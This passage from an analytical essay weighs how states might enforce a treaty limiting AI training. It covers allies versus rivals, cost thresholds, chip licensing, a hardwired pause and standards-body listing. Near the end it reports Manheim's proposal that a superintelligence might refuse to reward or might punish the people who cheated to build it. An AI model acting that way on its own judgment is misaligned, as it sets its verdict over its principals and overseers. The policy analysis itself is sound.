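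President Donald Trump would be unlikely to sign a limit on AI training. He repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI on 19 November 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A later president might sign one, and a successor might then withdraw, as Trump did from the Iran nuclear agreement. Finke notes that governments sometimes disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate, and leaves open how they should treat an illegitimate one. American allies could avoid having to punish the United States by accepting its withdrawal as legal.

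Those allies control much of what the United States would need. Persuasion, an American magazine that has published a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, says Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain for advanced chips. This is reassuring if the violator is China, but enforcing the agreement against the United States would require the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to withhold machines, chips and materials from the country that protects them.

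An embargo would also work slowly, because most AI chips are already in American data centres. MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, but a violator could finish many training runs before that mattered.

An ally acting alone, with an r of 2, a p of 0.1 and a C of 15, would not punish the United States even if it were certain of catastrophe, because it would expect to gain at most 5.7, which is less than C. If several allies acted together, and this raised p to 0.4 and lowered C to 8 for each of them, they would punish it once q exceeded about 34%. Each would still have to trust the others not to make a separate deal with Washington. When the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in October 2026, eight allies criticised it together but did not penalise it.

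Other countries can still put pressure on the United States, however. During a trade dispute in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons, and the United States lowered some tariffs in the truce that followed. Other countries could use access to their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, EU members and others allow AI products into their markets only if the developers accept safety tests and independent audits. Governments might find it easier to apply this condition to American companies than to impose sanctions on the United States, though the United States could still retaliate.

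#### A small state outside the agreement

A small state without nuclear weapons or a powerful protector would face the strictest enforcement. MIRI proposes that members deny non-members chips, ban imports of their AI services, and offer them access to members' computing power if they join. If r and C were both 1, a coalition with a 60% chance of stopping such a state would act even if q were zero.

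The small state would receive the harshest treatment even though it had never promised to limit its training. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, members have been more likely to face sanctions than non-members. The signatories could reply that a dangerous training run threatens them whether or not its owner has signed the agreement. But a dangerous run in the United States or China would threaten them too, so this does not justify treating the small state more harshly.

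Harsh enforcement may also fail. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to deal with a state that defies such a rule, but China limited the pressure on North Korea, which built nuclear weapons anyway. A small state could also be hiding another country's violation. MIRI warns that members might secretly move research to non-members, where there is less monitoring. If an American or Chinese company did this, punishing the host country would leave the main violator untouched.

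### When a company breaks the rules

Companies in the United States, China and other countries train the most advanced models, so the defector may be a company. Its government might not know, might know and do nothing, or might have encouraged it. Outsiders would often find it hard to tell which, so they could blame a violation in a friendly country on a rogue company and a similar one in a rival country on the government.

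Models of AI agreements usually treat each state as a single decision-maker, as Aarne and Petrie's model does with its two blocs. This leaves out much of the domestic politics that would affect compliance. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Compliance improved after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local governments. A province could protect a successful AI company in the same way, even if China's leaders wanted to keep the agreement.

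American companies could pressure the national government more openly. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own models to influence public opinion. He cites a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Most domestic groups that have pushed governments to punish friendly states, such as the Greek-American campaigners for the arms embargo on Turkey, cared about a particular victim. A secret training run has no obvious victim until something goes wrong, so the company may be better organised than its opponents.

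Domestic politics can strengthen enforcement as well as weaken it. Public opinion pushed Britain towards sanctions on Italy in 1935, and voters frightened of AI might demand action against an ally. But a model based only on national interests cannot predict when this will happen.

Punishing a company is also less damaging than punishing its country. Suppose that refusing chips to one company in an allied country, instead of penalising the whole country, lowers C from 3 to 1.5 and p from 0.6 to 0.4. A government would then act once q exceeds 1%, compared with 4.3% for a penalty on the whole country. For a company in a nuclear-armed rival, with an r of 10, a p of 0.1 and a C of 5, the threshold is 70%. That is still high, but the government would never have punished the rival itself. An agreement could let members penalise the company at once, and then its government if the government did not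 stop the company within a fixed number of days.

### Which rules would narrow the gap between friends and rivals

Some rules could make it unnecessary to accuse an ally. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if chips needed operating licences, states could refuse to renew the licences of any chips that went missing. The chips would stop working whether their owner had lost them or hidden them. An ally that said it had lost the chips could hardly object, since it would be no worse off if that were true. This would work less well against a country that could make its own chips without the licensing system or remove the system from existing ones.

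Even enforcement also depends on how many approvals a licence needs. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie consider requiring a signature from only one of several major states. The United States could then protect any ally by signing its licence, and China could do the same for any partner, so only a state with no major power willing to sign for it would risk being refused a licence.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chips could switch themselves off when someone exceeds a limit on training. A rule built into every chip would apply to friends and rivals alike, without any government having to decide on a penalty. But Aarne and Petrie see a serious drawback: a state that secretly found a way around the rule would gain a longer lead than under monitoring alone, because everyone else's chips would still obey it. With monitoring alone, the others could respond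 as soon as they detected the violation. They conclude that an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable, though it leaves governments free to spare their friends.

Another approach is to let many banks, companies and regulators apply the penalty. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of his Foreign Affairs article, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. He proposes an international standards organisation instead. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the same article, the organisation would certify countries that regulate AI properly and encourage trade in AI technology only among them. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, which makes banks reluctant to do business with countries by listing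 those with weak controls on money laundering.

A government might find it easier to let a technical body list an ally than to impose sanctions itself. But member governments could still lobby over the list, as they did over South Korea's nuclear experiments. The system would be weakest against the United States, because few foreign banks or technology companies could afford to stop dealing with it.

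Rules that slow down a violator would help against the strongest states too. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. As the old chips disappeared, even the United States or China would have to rebuild its stock before it could start a large training run. That delay would give other states more time to examine the evidence and agree on a response, and would make it less dangerous to approach an ally slowly and in private.

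The professors admit that the pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips, and that American and Chinese leaders might lack the patience for it. Both countries would also have to agree to it at the start. After that, its effect would depend less than that of any other proposal on anyone's willingness to punish them.

A few writers hope that AI could help with enforcement. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who gains by defecting should lose more than they gained. Manheim argues that if a future superintelligence shared broadly human values and learned of this agreement, it might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or might punish them. Such an enforcer would have no allies to protect. But it could act only after the agreement had failed to prevent superintelligence,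 and a violator confident of controlling its AI would have little reason to fear it.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. An agent working for a US government department, for example, would refuse to help with a prohibited training run even if no other country was willing to punish the United States. Other countries would still need to check that the department was using only such agents, because a government that wanted to cheat could give the work to an agent without the restriction.
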